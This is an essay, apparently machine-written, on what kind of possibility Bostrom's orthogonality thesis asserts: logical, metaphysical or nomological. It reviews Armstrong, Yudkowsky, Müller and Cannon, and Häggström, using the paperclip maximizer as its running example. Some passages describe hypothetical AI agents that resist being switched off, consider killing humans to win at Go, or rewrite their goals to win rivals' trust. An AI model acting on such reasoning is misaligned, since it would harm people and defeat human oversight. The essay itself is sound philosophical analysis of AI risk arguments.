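# Conceivability, metaphysical possibility and nomological possibility in the orthogonality thesis

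## The orthogonality thesis and the kinds of possibility it could assert

The orthogonality thesis is a claim in the philosophy of artificial intelligence about how an agent's intelligence relates to its final goals, meaning what it ultimately wants. Nick Bostrom put it forward under that name in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), where he describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". Orthogonal axes are at right angles, so a position on one does not determine the position on the other. Bostrom's claim is that nearly any level of intelligence "could in principle be combined" with nearly any final goal.

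The stock example is the paperclip maximizer, an imagined agent whose only final goal is to maximize the number of paperclips. If the thesis is true, such an agent could be dim, about as clever as a person, or superintelligent, meaning far better than the best humans at nearly everything. A superintelligent one would be extraordinarily good at getting paperclips made and would still have no other final goal. People who worry about AI care about the thesis because, if it holds, nobody can infer from a machine's intelligence that its goals are decent.

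Bostrom uses "intelligence" in a thin sense, to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", whatever the ends are. Some philosophers prefer a thicker notion of intelligence or rationality that also requires good judgment about what is worth wanting. Bostrom distinguishes the two with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday, so he would choose agony on Tuesday over a pinprick on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, because the man may still be a superb planner, which is enough for intelligence in the thin sense.

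A final goal is what an agent pursues for its own sake. A paperclip maximizer would also want steel, electricity and probably money, but only as means, and it would stop seeking any of them that no longer led to paperclips. The thesis concerns only final goals, so it is compatible with the idea, which Bostrom also defends, that intelligent agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means.

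Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very unintelligent system may be unable to hold a very complicated goal because it lacks the memory. An agent only "has" a goal if the goal is connected to its decisions, which may take some intelligence. And a mind that can rewrite itself and urgently wants to be stupid will probably not stay intelligent for long. His official statement applies "more or less" to both the level of intelligence and the goal. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, take this as a sign that he is describing what we should typically expect to be possible, not offering an infallible principle. So a single goal that fits badly with high intelligence does not refute him.

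That leaves the word "could", which is harder to pin down.

### Kinds of possibility

People use "can" and "cannot" to mean very different things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) opens with a list of examples: nobody can be both married and a bachelor, nothing can travel faster than light, one cannot get from London to New York in under an hour, and Fred cannot be the killer. Each is true on some natural reading, but for very different reasons. The first is true because of what "bachelor" means, the second because of a law of nature, the third because of the state of aviation, and the fourth because of the evidence that Fred is innocent.

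Philosophers usually distinguish these kinds of possibility using possible worlds. A possible world is a way the world could have been, with every detail settled. Ours is one of them, and in another, your parents never met. A proposition is possible if it is true in at least one possible world and necessary if it is true in all of them. One can talk this way without supposing that the other worlds exist anywhere.

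The widest kind of possibility is logical. *The Epistemology of Modality* (Mallozzi, Vaidya and Wallner, 2021) defines a proposition as logically possible if it is consistent with the laws of logic. A married bachelor is the usual example of something that fails this test, but the description becomes a contradiction, a man who is married and not married, only once "bachelor" is defined as "unmarried man". Presumably for this reason, the paper lists the example under a separate heading, conceptual possibility. For the orthogonality thesis, it seems harmless to treat the two kinds as one, because the question is whether the description of an agent contradicts itself once its terms are defined.

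Metaphysical possibility is narrower than logical possibility and harder to grasp. Roughly, it covers whatever could have existed, even if the laws of nature had been different. The standard example of the difference between the two is water that is not H2O. The phrase contains no contradiction, and nobody could have discovered what water consists of by thinking about the word. But the philosopher Saul Kripke argued that words like "water" and "gold" refer to the same substance in every possible world we use them to describe. If the lakes in some world are full of a different clear, drinkable liquid, they contain no water, rather than water with a different chemistry. On Kripke's view, then, water could not have been anything but H2O, even though chemists had to discover this by experiment. Philosophers call such truths a posteriori necessities. If there are any, a description can be free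 of contradiction and still describe something that could not have existed.

Philosophers disagree about how to define metaphysical possibility. Mallozzi and colleagues describe the definition in terms of possible worlds as traditional and mention a rival that appeals to "laws of metaphysics". They also cite philosophers who doubt that metaphysical possibility is a separate kind of possibility.

Nomological possibility, also known as physical possibility, is consistency with the actual laws of nature. Travel faster than light is nomologically impossible but, on the common view, possible in the other senses. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemology of Modality* gives a particle that travels faster than light as its example of something metaphysically possible. Reality could have had other laws, and some of them would allow such a particle.

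Epistemic possibility differs in kind from logical, metaphysical and nomological possibility. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Modality* describes it as "a way the world might yet be, given some body of information". For example, a mathematician with neither a proof nor a refutation of Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, can truly say that it might be true and that it might be false. Yet on the usual view mathematical truths could not have been otherwise, so one of the two is impossible in the other three senses. Something can also be possible in those senses without being epistemically possible. Human beings could have failed to evolve, but nobody who wonders whether they evolved can treat the question as open. Epistemic possibility also varies from person to person and changes as evidence comes in, while the other kinds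 do not.

The two are easy to confuse in talk about imagined machines. Someone who says "There might be a way to make a superintelligent paperclip maximizer" may only mean that they do not know whether there is one. "A superintelligent paperclip maximizer is possible" is a claim about the agent, and it could be false even though nobody has found anything wrong with it.

Epistemic possibility comes close to logical possibility in one limiting case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a reasoner with unlimited powers of thought but no observations. Anything that pure reasoning cannot exclude remains open for that reasoner, including "water is not H2O", since excluding it takes chemistry.

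Practical feasibility concerns what people could bring about with methods they can reach. A one-hour flight from London to New York would break no law of nature, but no existing plane is fast enough. Likewise, the laws of physics may permit a machine that no engineer will ever find a way to build.

On the standard picture, which Mallozzi and colleagues draw as nested regions, everything nomologically possible is metaphysically possible, and everything metaphysically possible is logically possible. Practical possibilities form a smaller region inside the nomological ones. The order reverses for necessity, so whatever is logically necessary is also necessary in the other senses. Some philosophers keep this nesting but hold that two of the regions coincide. David Chalmers holds this of the logical and metaphysical regions, and Sydney Shoemaker holds it of the metaphysical and nomological ones,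 because he takes the laws of nature to be metaphysically necessary.

### The thesis as a schema

With this vocabulary one can write the thesis as a schema, a sentence with a slot in it:

> For more or less every level of intelligence *i* and every final goal *g*: ◇ (there is an agent with intelligence *i* and final goal *g*).

The diamond is the logician's sign for "possibly", and it is the slot. Filling it in three ways gives three theses.

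- On the coherence reading, the description "agent with intelligence *i* and final goal *g*" involves no contradiction.
- On the metaphysical reading, reality could have contained such an agent, whatever the laws of nature.
- On the nomological reading, the actual laws of nature allow such an agent.

Because these kinds of possibility are nested, the nomological reading entails the metaphysical reading, which entails the coherence reading. Suppose the laws of nature allow a superintelligent paperclip maximizer. Then some possible world with our laws contains one, so one is metaphysically possible. Its description must also be coherent, because a contradiction is true in no possible world. These entailments hold for each pairing, so they also hold for the thesis as a whole. If nearly every pairing is nomologically possible, then nearly every pairing is also metaphysically possible and coherent.

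None of the entailments holds in reverse. Water that is not H2O illustrates how something could be coherent but metaphysically impossible, and the faster-than-light particle illustrates how something could be metaphysically possible but contrary to the laws of nature. These examples don't settle whether any pairing of intelligence and goal is like either of them.

Refuting a weaker reading also refutes the stronger ones. A contradiction in the description of a superintelligent paperclip maximizer would rule out that pairing of intelligence and goal on all three readings. A law of nature that tied high intelligence to benevolent goals would rule it out on the nomological reading but not on the coherence reading, nor on the metaphysical reading unless Shoemaker is right about laws. An actual example of a pairing would show that the pairing is possible on every reading, since whatever is actual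 is possible in all three senses.

The diamond comes after "every level of intelligence and every final goal", so the schema requires only that each pairing exist in some possible world, not that a single world contain every kind of agent. The schema also implies nothing about how common any pairing is. On the nomological reading, one physically permissible design for a superintelligent paperclip maximizer would be enough for that pairing, even if almost every process that produces superintelligence produced something else.

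Miller and colleagues find an ambiguity in Bostrom's phrase "can freely vary". Strong orthogonality is the claim that in any given environment, more or less any level of intelligence is compatible with more or less any final goal. Weak orthogonality is the claim that for more or less any such pair, there are some environments in which the two are compatible. Their counterexamples are cases like that of a paperclip maximizer living among powerful rivals who can partly inspect its goals. It works out that it will get more paperclips in the end if it rewrites itself to care about the rivals too, since they will then trust it, so its intelligence leads it to change its goal. They say this counts only against strong orthogonality, and they accept the thesis in full where the agent is by far the most powerful thing around. The schema above is a weak claim in their sense, because a possibility needs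 only one possible world, and the environment is part of that world.

The exceptions allowed by "more or less" also depend on the reading. The philosopher Stuart Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence*, a 2013 defence of the thesis, excludes any goal that would take five planets' worth of material to describe, since an agent with such a goal could not function on any reasonable scale. The obstacle is physical and involves no contradiction, so the nomological reading needs this exception but the coherence reading does not. We should expect the list of exceptions to grow as the reading gets stronger, and at some point a critic may reasonably ask whether "more or less any" still accurately describes the goals that remain.

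A similar point applies to levels of intelligence. If physics limits how intelligent anything can be, then no goal can be combined with a level above that limit, and the nomological reading would fail for those levels for a reason that has nothing to do with goals. The sensible fix is to make the claim conditional, so that if some physically possible agent reaches a given level, nearly any goal could be combined with that level.

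### How the main texts word it

Bostrom begins by writing that one "can easily conceive" of an AI whose only final goal is to count the sand grains on the Philippine island of Boracay, to calculate digits of pi forever, or to maximize the paperclips in its future light cone (the region of space and time that its actions could ever affect). This remark best fits the coherence reading. Philosophers have long disputed whether being able to conceive of something, such as an agent of this kind, is also a reason to think it could have existed.

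Bostrom writes that each point on the graph of intelligence against motivation "represents a logically possible artificial agent, modulo some weak constraints". In his fourth footnote he repeats that the thesis implies the logical possibility of nearly every combination, but he denies that it implies anything about what would be "practically easy". Even people who knew how to build a superintelligence might find it very hard to give it a chosen goal. Logical possibility is the widest kind, and Bostrom does not say in these passages whether he also means metaphysical or nomological possibility. The phrase "in principle" in his official statement fits all three.

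Read literally, the 2012 paper states the coherence reading, but several passages suggest the nomological one. The paper makes an exception for what a small memory can hold, which is odd in a claim about bare logical possibility. Directly after the line about conceiving, Bostrom adds that it would be easier to create an AI with simple goals like these than one with humanlike values, which is a remark about engineering. He also says he chose the thin notion of intelligence because it is the relevant one for working out what different kinds of systems would do, and that purpose seems to require systems that could exist under our laws of nature. Some critics see equivocation in this. A more charitable reading is that Bostrom thought the stronger, nomological claim was also true and did not separate the two.

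His 2014 book *Superintelligence* hardly changes the modal wording. The blog post *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014) compares the two versions. The book keeps "logically possible" but replaces the "weak constraints" with "some qualifications" that one could add. According to the post, these qualifications strictly speaking defeat the thesis rather than merely obscure it. The post still grants that final goals probably vary far more among possible minds than our acquaintance with humans and animals would suggest.

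Armstrong is the most careful of the thesis's defenders about what "can" means. He concedes that the thesis, "taken literally, is false", because some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be much less efficient. He excludes these goals and unmanageably complex ones. He treats the thesis as a claim about which agents could exist, and declines to defend the idea that intelligence and goals vary freely over time. Since one can always make an agent less intelligent, he only needs to defend the thesis for highly intelligent agents, and his restricted version is that "high-intelligence agents can exist having more or less any final goals".

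He says that "can exist" has two senses, existing in theory and being something we could build, but the body of the paper uses three.

Armstrong first considers agents in theory, which include every possible algorithm, however impractical. His leading example is AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a reward-seeking agent that no computer can run. This supports the coherence reading, and perhaps the metaphysical one, though he does not raise that question. He then asks for agents that "could actually exist in our world", while "still not requiring that we be able or likely to build them". This is almost exactly the nomological reading, and he defends it by imagining an AIXI-like super-agent whose task is to design a machine that obeys our physics. His claim about the remaining sense, practical feasibility, which he does not say he has proved, is that if we could construct human-level or superintelligent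 AIs at all, there would be "extremely little constraint" on the final goals they could have.

His abstract lists AIXI among the agents that "can exist in our universe", but the body of the paper calls AIXI impossible in practice. Someone who read only the abstract could easily conclude that AIXI already establishes the nomological reading.

Armstrong also distinguishes two ways the buildable version could fail. Under what he calls incompleteness, there are large categories of goals that no superintelligence we designed could have. Under convergence, every superintelligence we designed would end up with one of a small set of goals. Incompleteness would make the buildable version false, but it would not refute the nomological reading, because the laws of nature might allow a superintelligence to have a goal that no human method could give it.

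The other much-cited statement is *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote for the online encyclopedia Arbital. The AI Alignment Forum now hosts it, last updated in February 2025. *Orthogonality Thesis* describes the thesis as "an assertion about the logical design space of possible cognitive agents". This space contains all the ways a mind could work, and the thesis is that "there exists at least one possible agent" in it with the goal in question. Not every design has to suit every goal. For example, a bounded relative of AIXI can only have goals about its own sensory input, and Yudkowsky does not count that against the thesis. So far this is the schema with "possibly" read as "somewhere in design space". The coherence reading fits best, since a design is abstract and can be described whether or not anybody runs it.

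Yudkowsky distinguishes a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. (These are not the weak and strong forms of Miller and colleagues.) In the weak form, an agent that optimizes for paperclips exists somewhere in the space of possible agents. In the strong form, the agent also needs no added complication or inefficiency in its design, so pursuing the goal is no harder for it than the goal itself makes it. Yudkowsky explains this by imagining rich aliens who offer us a fortune for every paperclip. An agent that simply wanted paperclips could come up with any plan that we could come up with to earn the money. If such an agent could keep going only by failing to notice how pointless paperclips are, and this blindness made it less capable, the strong form would be false but the weak form might still be true. The strong form is thus more than a claim of possibility, because it also compares how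 well two minds would work.

Yudkowsky says in this connection that the thesis is meant to be "empirically-true-in-practice, not true-by-definition". That sounds like the nomological reading, since observation has little to do with whether a description contradicts itself. But he is ruling out a trivial defense of the thesis, which counts every difficulty of remaining a paperclip maximizer as part of the difficulty of making paperclips, so that the thesis comes out true no matter what minds are like. "Empirically" may therefore mean little more than "not trivially". His phrases probably fit together most naturally if the weak form gets the coherence reading and the strong form gets the nomological one, but he does not make that division himself.

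Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restated the thesis in connection with their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Orthogonality*, a page in the book's online supplement, uses tiny titanium cubes in place of paperclips. It presents the strong form of the thesis, that pursuing a goal for its own sake is in principle "almost never that much harder" than pursuing the same goal as a means to something else. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that for every mind able to work out how to make the cubes in return for payment, there is another mind with those same calculations wired directly into its actions. They conclude that it is possible for "machine intelligences" to pursue cubes with no regard for morality. "There is another mind" could still refer to a point in an abstract space, but machine intelligences are physical things, so the conclusion leans towards the nomological reading. Like Bostrom's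 footnote, the page disclaims practical feasibility. Any given method of growing AIs will make some preferences easier to instil than others, and the thesis has no bearing on which.

Other recent writers adopt different readings. Chang (2026), a Stanford computer scientist, gives the plainest version of the coherence reading in *Architectural Wisdom*, a paper on AI governance. Chang calls intelligence and final goals "logically independent" and describes a superintelligence with a corrupt objective as "a coherent possibility, not a contradiction in terms".

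*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) states the thesis negatively, saying that there is "no intrinsic relationship" between intelligence and final goals, so having trained a very capable system does not guarantee that it will have any particular goal. Because this version refers to systems we have trained, it is close to the nomological reading. But the claim about guarantees is much weaker than the schema. If every superintelligence had to want either paperclips or postage stamps, high intelligence would guarantee no particular goal, yet the orthogonality thesis would still be false, since a superintelligence would be unable to have nearly all other goals.

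*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) criticizes the thesis, which it states as the claim that "in theory, an intelligent agent could pursue any goal", however trivial or bizarre. The phrase "in theory" requires only the coherence reading. The paper objects that stories about an AI turning the Earth into paperclips are "highly unrealistic", because intelligence as it actually evolved is full of values from the start. This point about evolution could count against the nomological reading if it carries over to machines, but it does not show that the description of a superintelligent paperclip maximizer is self-contradictory.

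## Logical coherence: when the description of an agent contradicts itself

The weakest reading of the orthogonality thesis requires only that descriptions such as "superintelligent paperclip maximizer" contain no contradiction. Whether they contain one depends on how much of the words' meaning we consider.

Formal consistency is too easy a test of whether an agent's description is coherent, since every pairing of intelligence and goal would pass it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the idea that logical necessities hold because of the nature of the logical constants, which are expressions like "and", "not" and "every". By that standard, "something is a superintelligence and a paperclip maximizer" is consistent, because its form, "something is F and G", is not contradictory. "Something is a bachelor and married" has the same form and also passes, although the meaning of "bachelor"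 rules it out.

Conceptual coherence is a stricter standard. It requires a description to be free of contradiction once its words are defined, which rules out the married bachelor. To apply this standard to the paperclip maximizer, we need definitions of "final goal" and "superintelligent", and people disagree about the definition of "superintelligent" in a way that changes the result.

### Goals that refer to the agent's own mind

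A few goals cause problems under any definition of intelligence. Armstrong gives the example of an agent whose goal is to prove the Gödel statement of a smarter version of itself. Kurt Gödel showed that for any consistent formal system that can do basic arithmetic, and whose axioms a computer could list, there is a true sentence the system cannot prove. He also showed how to construct such a sentence, called the system's Gödel statement. Armstrong's example treats an agent's ability to prove things as a formal system of this kind.

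Suppose the smarter self could prove everything the present self can, and more. The present self then has no hope of proving the statement, because even the smarter self cannot. Making the agent smarter doesn't help, since there is then a still smarter self with its own Gödel statement. Armstrong concludes that the goal is "mathematically incompatible with changes in intelligence". That seems right, but it applies only to changing an agent's intelligence. We can describe, without contradiction, an agent at each level of intelligence that has this wish and never fulfils it. But we cannot raise an agent's intelligence while holding fixed the statement it wants to prove, because its intelligence determines which statement that is. This fits poorly with Bostrom's picture of two axes along which agents "freely vary". It matters less for the schema, which needs only a separate possible agent for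 each pairing of intelligence and goal.

The wish to be much less efficient is similar. Armstrong adds an indirect version, in which the agent wants to impress people who want it to be less efficient. He allows that one could argue such an agent might start at any level of intelligence. But like Bostrom, he doubts it would stay there long, and he finds it hard to see how it could have become intelligent in the first place. The first objection is about the agent's future and the second is about its past. A superintelligence about to wreck its own code because it wants to be stupid would be strange and short-lived, but a description of it just before it did so would not contradict itself.

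Defining intelligence as success at one's own goals would lead to a contradiction. Suppose an agent's only goal is to fail to achieve its goal. If it fails, it has succeeded, and if it succeeds, it has failed, so its intelligence can't be scored consistently. The thin sense of intelligence avoids this problem, because an agent can be skilled at planning whether or not it achieves its goal.

Yudkowsky gives a stranger example, the goal "Make paperclips for some terminal reason other than valuing paperclips". ("Terminal" is his word for "final".) Having paperclips as a final goal is the same as valuing them for their own sake, so an agent that fitted this description would both value them in that way and not do so. This seems to be a contradiction of the same kind as the married bachelor. Yudkowsky attributes the problem to the fact that such goals specify how the agent must think as well as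 what it must bring about, and he restricts the thesis to goals that "just talk about paperclips" or some other result. The restriction seems reasonable, and the thesis still covers the ordinary paperclip maximizer, since its goal has nothing to do with its own mind.

### Impossible goals and possible agents

A goal can also be contradictory in itself. An agent can still have such a goal, because it can want something that it cannot get. For centuries, people tried to square the circle with ruler and compass, which cannot be done.

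Armstrong makes this point in a footnote about modus ponens, the rule that lets us infer Q from "if P then Q" and P. He calls "construct a disproof of Modus Ponens (within classical logic)" a "perfectly fine goal" for an intelligence. The agent would soon realize that this amounts to proving classical logic inconsistent, which Armstrong notes mathematicians have occasionally attempted.

Yudkowsky's example is the goal of making the number of apples on a table even and odd at the same time. He uses it to make a different point, that we could not do this even if aliens offered to pay us. On his version of the thesis, an agent is only as tractable as its goal, so he does not expect any mind to be good at pursuing this one. This is compatible with Armstrong's footnote, because an agent can have an impossible goal even though no agent can be good at achieving it.

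The apple goal raises a difficulty that is easy to miss in the modus ponens example. A mathematician who wants to find an inconsistency in logic can at least search for one. A superintelligence with the apple goal would see at once that no arrangement of apples counts as success, so every action would score the same. Its behaviour would not distinguish it from an agent that wanted a round square, or perhaps from one that wanted nothing. Armstrong's working definition is that an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions, and it is hard to see how this agent could qualify. Bostrom, too, requires that a goal be connected to the agent's decisions. A very intelligent agent may therefore be unable to really have a goal that it knows to be contradictory. A defender of the thesis can concede this, because "more or less any final goal" allows for exceptions.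 The concession does not affect the running example, since making paperclips is possible.

### Thin intelligence and the charge of triviality

When an agent's goal is achievable and concerns only the outside world, whether its description is coherent depends on the definition of intelligence. In the thin sense, a superintelligent paperclip maximizer is an agent that is extremely good at predicting, planning and choosing means, and that wants only paperclips for their own sake. The first half of that description specifies no ends, so it is hard to see how the second half could contradict it.

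The thin sense does exclude some descriptions of agents. Yudkowsky considers the objection that arguments for the thesis prove too much, because similar arguments would show that there are minds that think 2 + 2 = 5. On the coherence reading, the two cases differ because a false belief about arithmetic makes an agent's predictions and plans worse, and so counts against its intelligence by definition, while an odd final goal does not.

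The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The survey *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) says that this definition treats intelligence as separable from goals and thereby endorses the orthogonality thesis. The survey adopts a different definition, on which a system's purpose is what it does and its body already implies some of its goals. Under this definition, we cannot simply swap one goal for another and leave everything else in place, for reasons unrelated to morality.

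If the thesis follows from a definition, it may be too trivial to be worth stating. Armstrong describes an AI whose program contains a utility function (a rule that scores outcomes) and which acts to get the highest expected score. He says the thesis "would be trivially true" for such AIs, since we could replace the function with any other. His 2012 draft said that the thesis also "seems trivially true" for theoretical agents with unlimited computing power, while the published version says only that it "seems true". A critical forum post, *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses*, calls the bare claim of theoretical possibility "the trivially defensible position".

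Armstrong anticipates the charge and replies that many people deny the thesis. He cites András Kornai, who draws on the philosopher Alan Gewirth. Gewirth argued that an agent contradicts itself unless it accepts a "Principle of Generic Consistency", which requires it to respect the freedom and well-being of other agents. If Gewirth were right, the paperclip maximizer's own commitments would contradict each other, but a description of an agent with inconsistent commitments can still be consistent. To derive a contradiction in the description, one would also have to assume that a superintelligence has no inconsistent commitments and that accepting the principle guarantees acting on it.

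I think it is mostly fair to call the coherence reading trivial on the thin sense. A trivial truth is still useful against somebody who denies it, and Armstrong shows how easily the wrong word can make this one seem deniable. In the draft, he writes that "All human-designed rational beings would follow the same morality" sounds plausible to him, whereas "All human-designed superefficient algorithms would accomplish the same task" seems ridiculous. The two sentences are meant to express the same claim, but only "rational" suggests good judgment about ends.

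### Thick intelligence

Suppose we define intelligence to include judging ends well. If caring about nothing except paperclips is a gross error of judgment, a superintelligent paperclip maximizer would be superb at judging ends and also terrible at it. The description would contradict itself, so the thesis would fail for this pairing on every reading.

This argument works only if "judging ends well" includes being guided by the judgment, because someone might judge correctly that paperclips are worthless and go on making them. (One can also argue that moral judgment motivates by its nature, but that would be a claim about moral judgment, not about the word "intelligence".) The critic also needs the premise that some ends really are better than others.

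Chang, who wants to distinguish intelligence from wisdom, considers the rival view that wisdom is only intelligence with more computing power and better data. One of Chang's replies is that if intelligence implied wisdom, the orthogonality thesis would be false. That is correct, but it will not persuade people who hold the rival view, because they have no reason to accept the thesis for intelligence as they understand it.

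### One word in two premises

Müller and Cannon (2021) give the most developed argument from definitions in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, and it does not rest on a stipulation of this kind. They reconstruct the usual case for thinking that AI might wipe out humanity from two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control, and the second is the orthogonality thesis. They accept both premises only if "intelligence" means something different in each, in which case the conclusion does not follow.

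They argue that the premise about control concerns general intelligence, the human kind but more of it. Bostrom's 2014 book, for example, defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance "in virtually all domains of interest". The orthogonality thesis concerns intelligence in the thin, instrumental sense. Even if general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence, the thesis would hold only for that part of it.

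Müller and Cannon consider whether one meaning of "intelligence" could serve for both premises, and first try general intelligence. Humans can think about their goals, including on ethical grounds, and a person raised to count grains of sand could come to see this as a waste of a life. A general superintelligence should be able to do at least as much. A defender of the orthogonality thesis would have to say that intelligent agents cannot reflect on their goals, that they can but would not, that they would reflect but never revise their goals, or that they would revise them but not act on the result. Müller and Cannon reply that humans sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the result.

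Müller and Cannon then consider instrumental intelligence. Game-playing programs such as AlphaZero are already superhuman in this sense, and nobody fears them, because an ordinary chess program has no information about the world beyond the board. In the frightening stories, the program reasons about the world outside the game. It realizes that it cannot win if someone turns it off, and that it would do better with more electricity or with no humans around. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out orders, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is. A dangerous machine would have to be like the general. They ask why a machine that can think "I should kill all humans because that would improve my chances of winning" could not also think "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". They find the line between such thoughts arbitrary.

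This question does not make the paperclip maximizer incoherent. Müller and Cannon claim only that the thesis, read in terms of general intelligence, needs "very substantial new arguments". Their evidence is that humans sometimes revise their goals. This shows that general intelligence is compatible with revising goals, but to refute the thesis they would need to show that general intelligence requires it. They also take the thesis to rule out any relation between intelligence and the ability to reflect on goals. The schema does not imply this, because a paperclip maximizer could reflect on its goal and keep it.

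### Häggström's reply

Häggström (2021) describes roughly this agent in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. Of the four options, he rejects an agent that cannot reflect on its goals, because it would not be a superintelligence. He also rejects an agent that revises its goals but does not act on them, because an AI's goals are by definition what it acts to achieve. He leaves open whether a superintelligence would often reflect on its final goals, and suspects that this could depend on its design.

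Häggström's case rests on the remaining option, that the agent would reflect but hardly ever revise its goal. Suppose something prompts the paperclip maximizer to ask whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. Because it has not yet changed its goal, it compares the two by the number of paperclips each would produce, and in most situations keeping its current goal produces more. The exceptions are like those of Miller and colleagues, where changing the goal brings more paperclips. In Häggström's example, a stronger AI threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the maximizer adopts the ecological goal, and offers 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it does. Häggström concludes that all of this reasoning serves a goal, and says he can see no part of intelligence that isn't instrumental.

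The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such a clever paperclip maximizer could not look beyond its narrow goal and see that ecosystems matter more. Häggström answered that an agent that did so would never have been a paperclip maximizer, because its goal would have been something like making paperclips until it found a worthier aim. He later conceded that this involves "a bit of circularity", since he was assuming that stable final goals of this kind are possible, which is part of the theory he was defending.

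How much the circularity matters depends on the reading. The coherence reading concerns a description, which may stipulate that the agent's goal is final and that reflection does not dislodge it. Nothing Müller and Cannon say makes that stipulation contradictory unless we define "general intelligence" to include revising bad goals. The circularity is a serious problem on the stronger readings, because we cannot stipulate that such a mind could exist.

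Häggström addresses the thoughts that are supposedly out of the machine's reach by separating considering a proposition from concluding that it is true. A superintelligence can consider anything we can, but it may fail to reach some conclusions because they are false, just as greater intelligence makes it harder to believe that the moon is made of green cheese. He first suggests that "killing all humans has negative utility" is false for a machine that cares only about Go, since for that machine "negative utility" means fewer wins. This is not very convincing, because Müller and Cannon presumably meant something else by the claim. His argument is better when he states the claim independently of the machine's goal, for example that killing everyone would reduce the world's balance of pleasure over suffering. The machine could accept this and still not care. No thought is then inaccessible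 to it, and the arbitrary line disappears, unless understanding such facts necessarily makes an agent care about them.

### What a definition cannot settle

Yudkowsky is impatient with thick definitions. He thinks that if an agent is clever enough to build Dyson spheres, vast structures that capture a star's energy, it makes no practical difference whether we call it "intelligent" or its ends "reasonable". A definition that excludes paperclip maximizers would make an actual paperclip maximizer no less powerful. He compares excluding them by definition to the "No True Scotsman" fallacy, in which someone protects a generalization about Scots by declaring that the exceptions are not true Scots.

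This answers the purely verbal objection. If we refuse to call a machine that turns the Earth into paperclips intelligent, we need another word for what it is so good at, and the thesis can be restated with that word. This doesn't answer Müller and Cannon, who ask whether a machine could have that power without also having the kind of understanding that would lead it to question its goal. Dung rightly says in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* that an opponent of the thesis needs to hold that moral reasoning and knowledge constrain a system's final goals. Yudkowsky himself says that one way to reject the thesis is to claim a version of this, that a paperclip maximizer must fall short as a mind in some way that makes it less capable.

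A commenter on Armstrong's 2012 draft suggested that an agent might need "philosophical ability" to improve itself beyond a certain point, and that the same ability might reliably lead it to adopt one particular goal. Armstrong replied that he was trying to show that this was very unlikely, not impossible. The thin definition of intelligence does not mention philosophical ability, so even if the commenter were right, the description of a superintelligent paperclip maximizer would still be coherent, in the same way that "water that is not H2O" is coherent.

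## Conceivability and the imagined agents used to support the thesis

It is easy to picture a superintelligent paperclip maximizer, and tempting to conclude that there could have been one. Spelled out, the reasoning has two premises:

1. A superintelligent paperclip maximizer is conceivable.
2. Whatever is conceivable in the relevant way is metaphysically possible.
3. Therefore, a superintelligent paperclip maximizer is metaphysically possible.

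If the premises are true, reflection alone is enough to establish the metaphysical reading of the thesis for this pairing, and similar arguments might cover other goals. Bostrom never states the argument in this form. He remarks that one can easily conceive of such an AI, and the reader has to supply the remaining steps.

Premise 2 is controversial because of examples like water that is not H2O. The argument works only if both premises use "conceivable" in the same sense, so premise 1 is less safe than it looks. If "conceivable" means that nobody has noticed a problem, premise 1 is obviously true but premise 2 is indefensible. A more demanding sense makes premise 2 more plausible but premise 1 harder to establish.

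### Chalmers's distinctions

Two of Chalmers's distinctions between senses of "conceivable" matter here. The first is between prima facie and ideal conceivability. Something is prima facie conceivable for you if, after some thought, it seems to you to pass the test for conceivability. It is ideally conceivable if no better reasoning would overturn that judgment. For example, suppose someone will prove a mathematical statement next year. Its denial may be prima facie conceivable to everyone today, but it is not ideally conceivable, because good enough reasoning would already rule it out.

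The second distinction is between negative and positive conceivability. A statement is negatively conceivable if reasoning alone does not rule it out. It is positively conceivable if you can imagine a situation in which, after thinking it through, you find that the statement is true. Goldbach's conjecture and its denial are both prima facie negatively conceivable for anyone who cannot settle the conjecture. Positively conceiving of its denial requires more than picturing famous mathematicians announcing a counterexample at a conference. That scene contains only strong evidence that the conjecture is false, since the mathematicians could have made a mistake. Chalmers thinks that prima facie positive conceivability is a much better guide to possibility than prima facie negative conceivability, and that only ideal conceivability could be a perfect guide.

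The superintelligent paperclip maximizer is prima facie negatively conceivable, at least if intelligence is understood in the thin sense. People have looked for a contradiction and have not found one that survives a careful definition of the terms. This is weak evidence of possibility, since both Goldbach's conjecture and its denial can pass the same test.

A scenario is ideally negatively conceivable only if even an ideal reasoner could not rule it out without observation. Suppose that a sufficiently good reasoner could work out, without observation, that anyone who fully understands certain moral truths must care about them, and that a superintelligence must understand them. A superintelligent paperclip maximizer would then not be ideally conceivable, even though its definition contains no contradiction. Whether understanding and caring are linked in this way depends largely on whether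 there could be an amoralist, someone who knows what is right and does not care.

Positive conceivability depends on what we actually imagine. Most people probably picture machines stripping a planet and leaving heaps of paperclips behind, but many agents that are not paperclip maximizers could produce the same scene. The machine might be making paperclips for pay, as we would if Yudkowsky's rich aliens paid us to. It might be a stupid device following a very long list of instructions that somebody else wrote, or it might want pleasure and happen to get it from paperclips. To exclude these possibilities, we also have to imagine the machine's goals and how it reasons.

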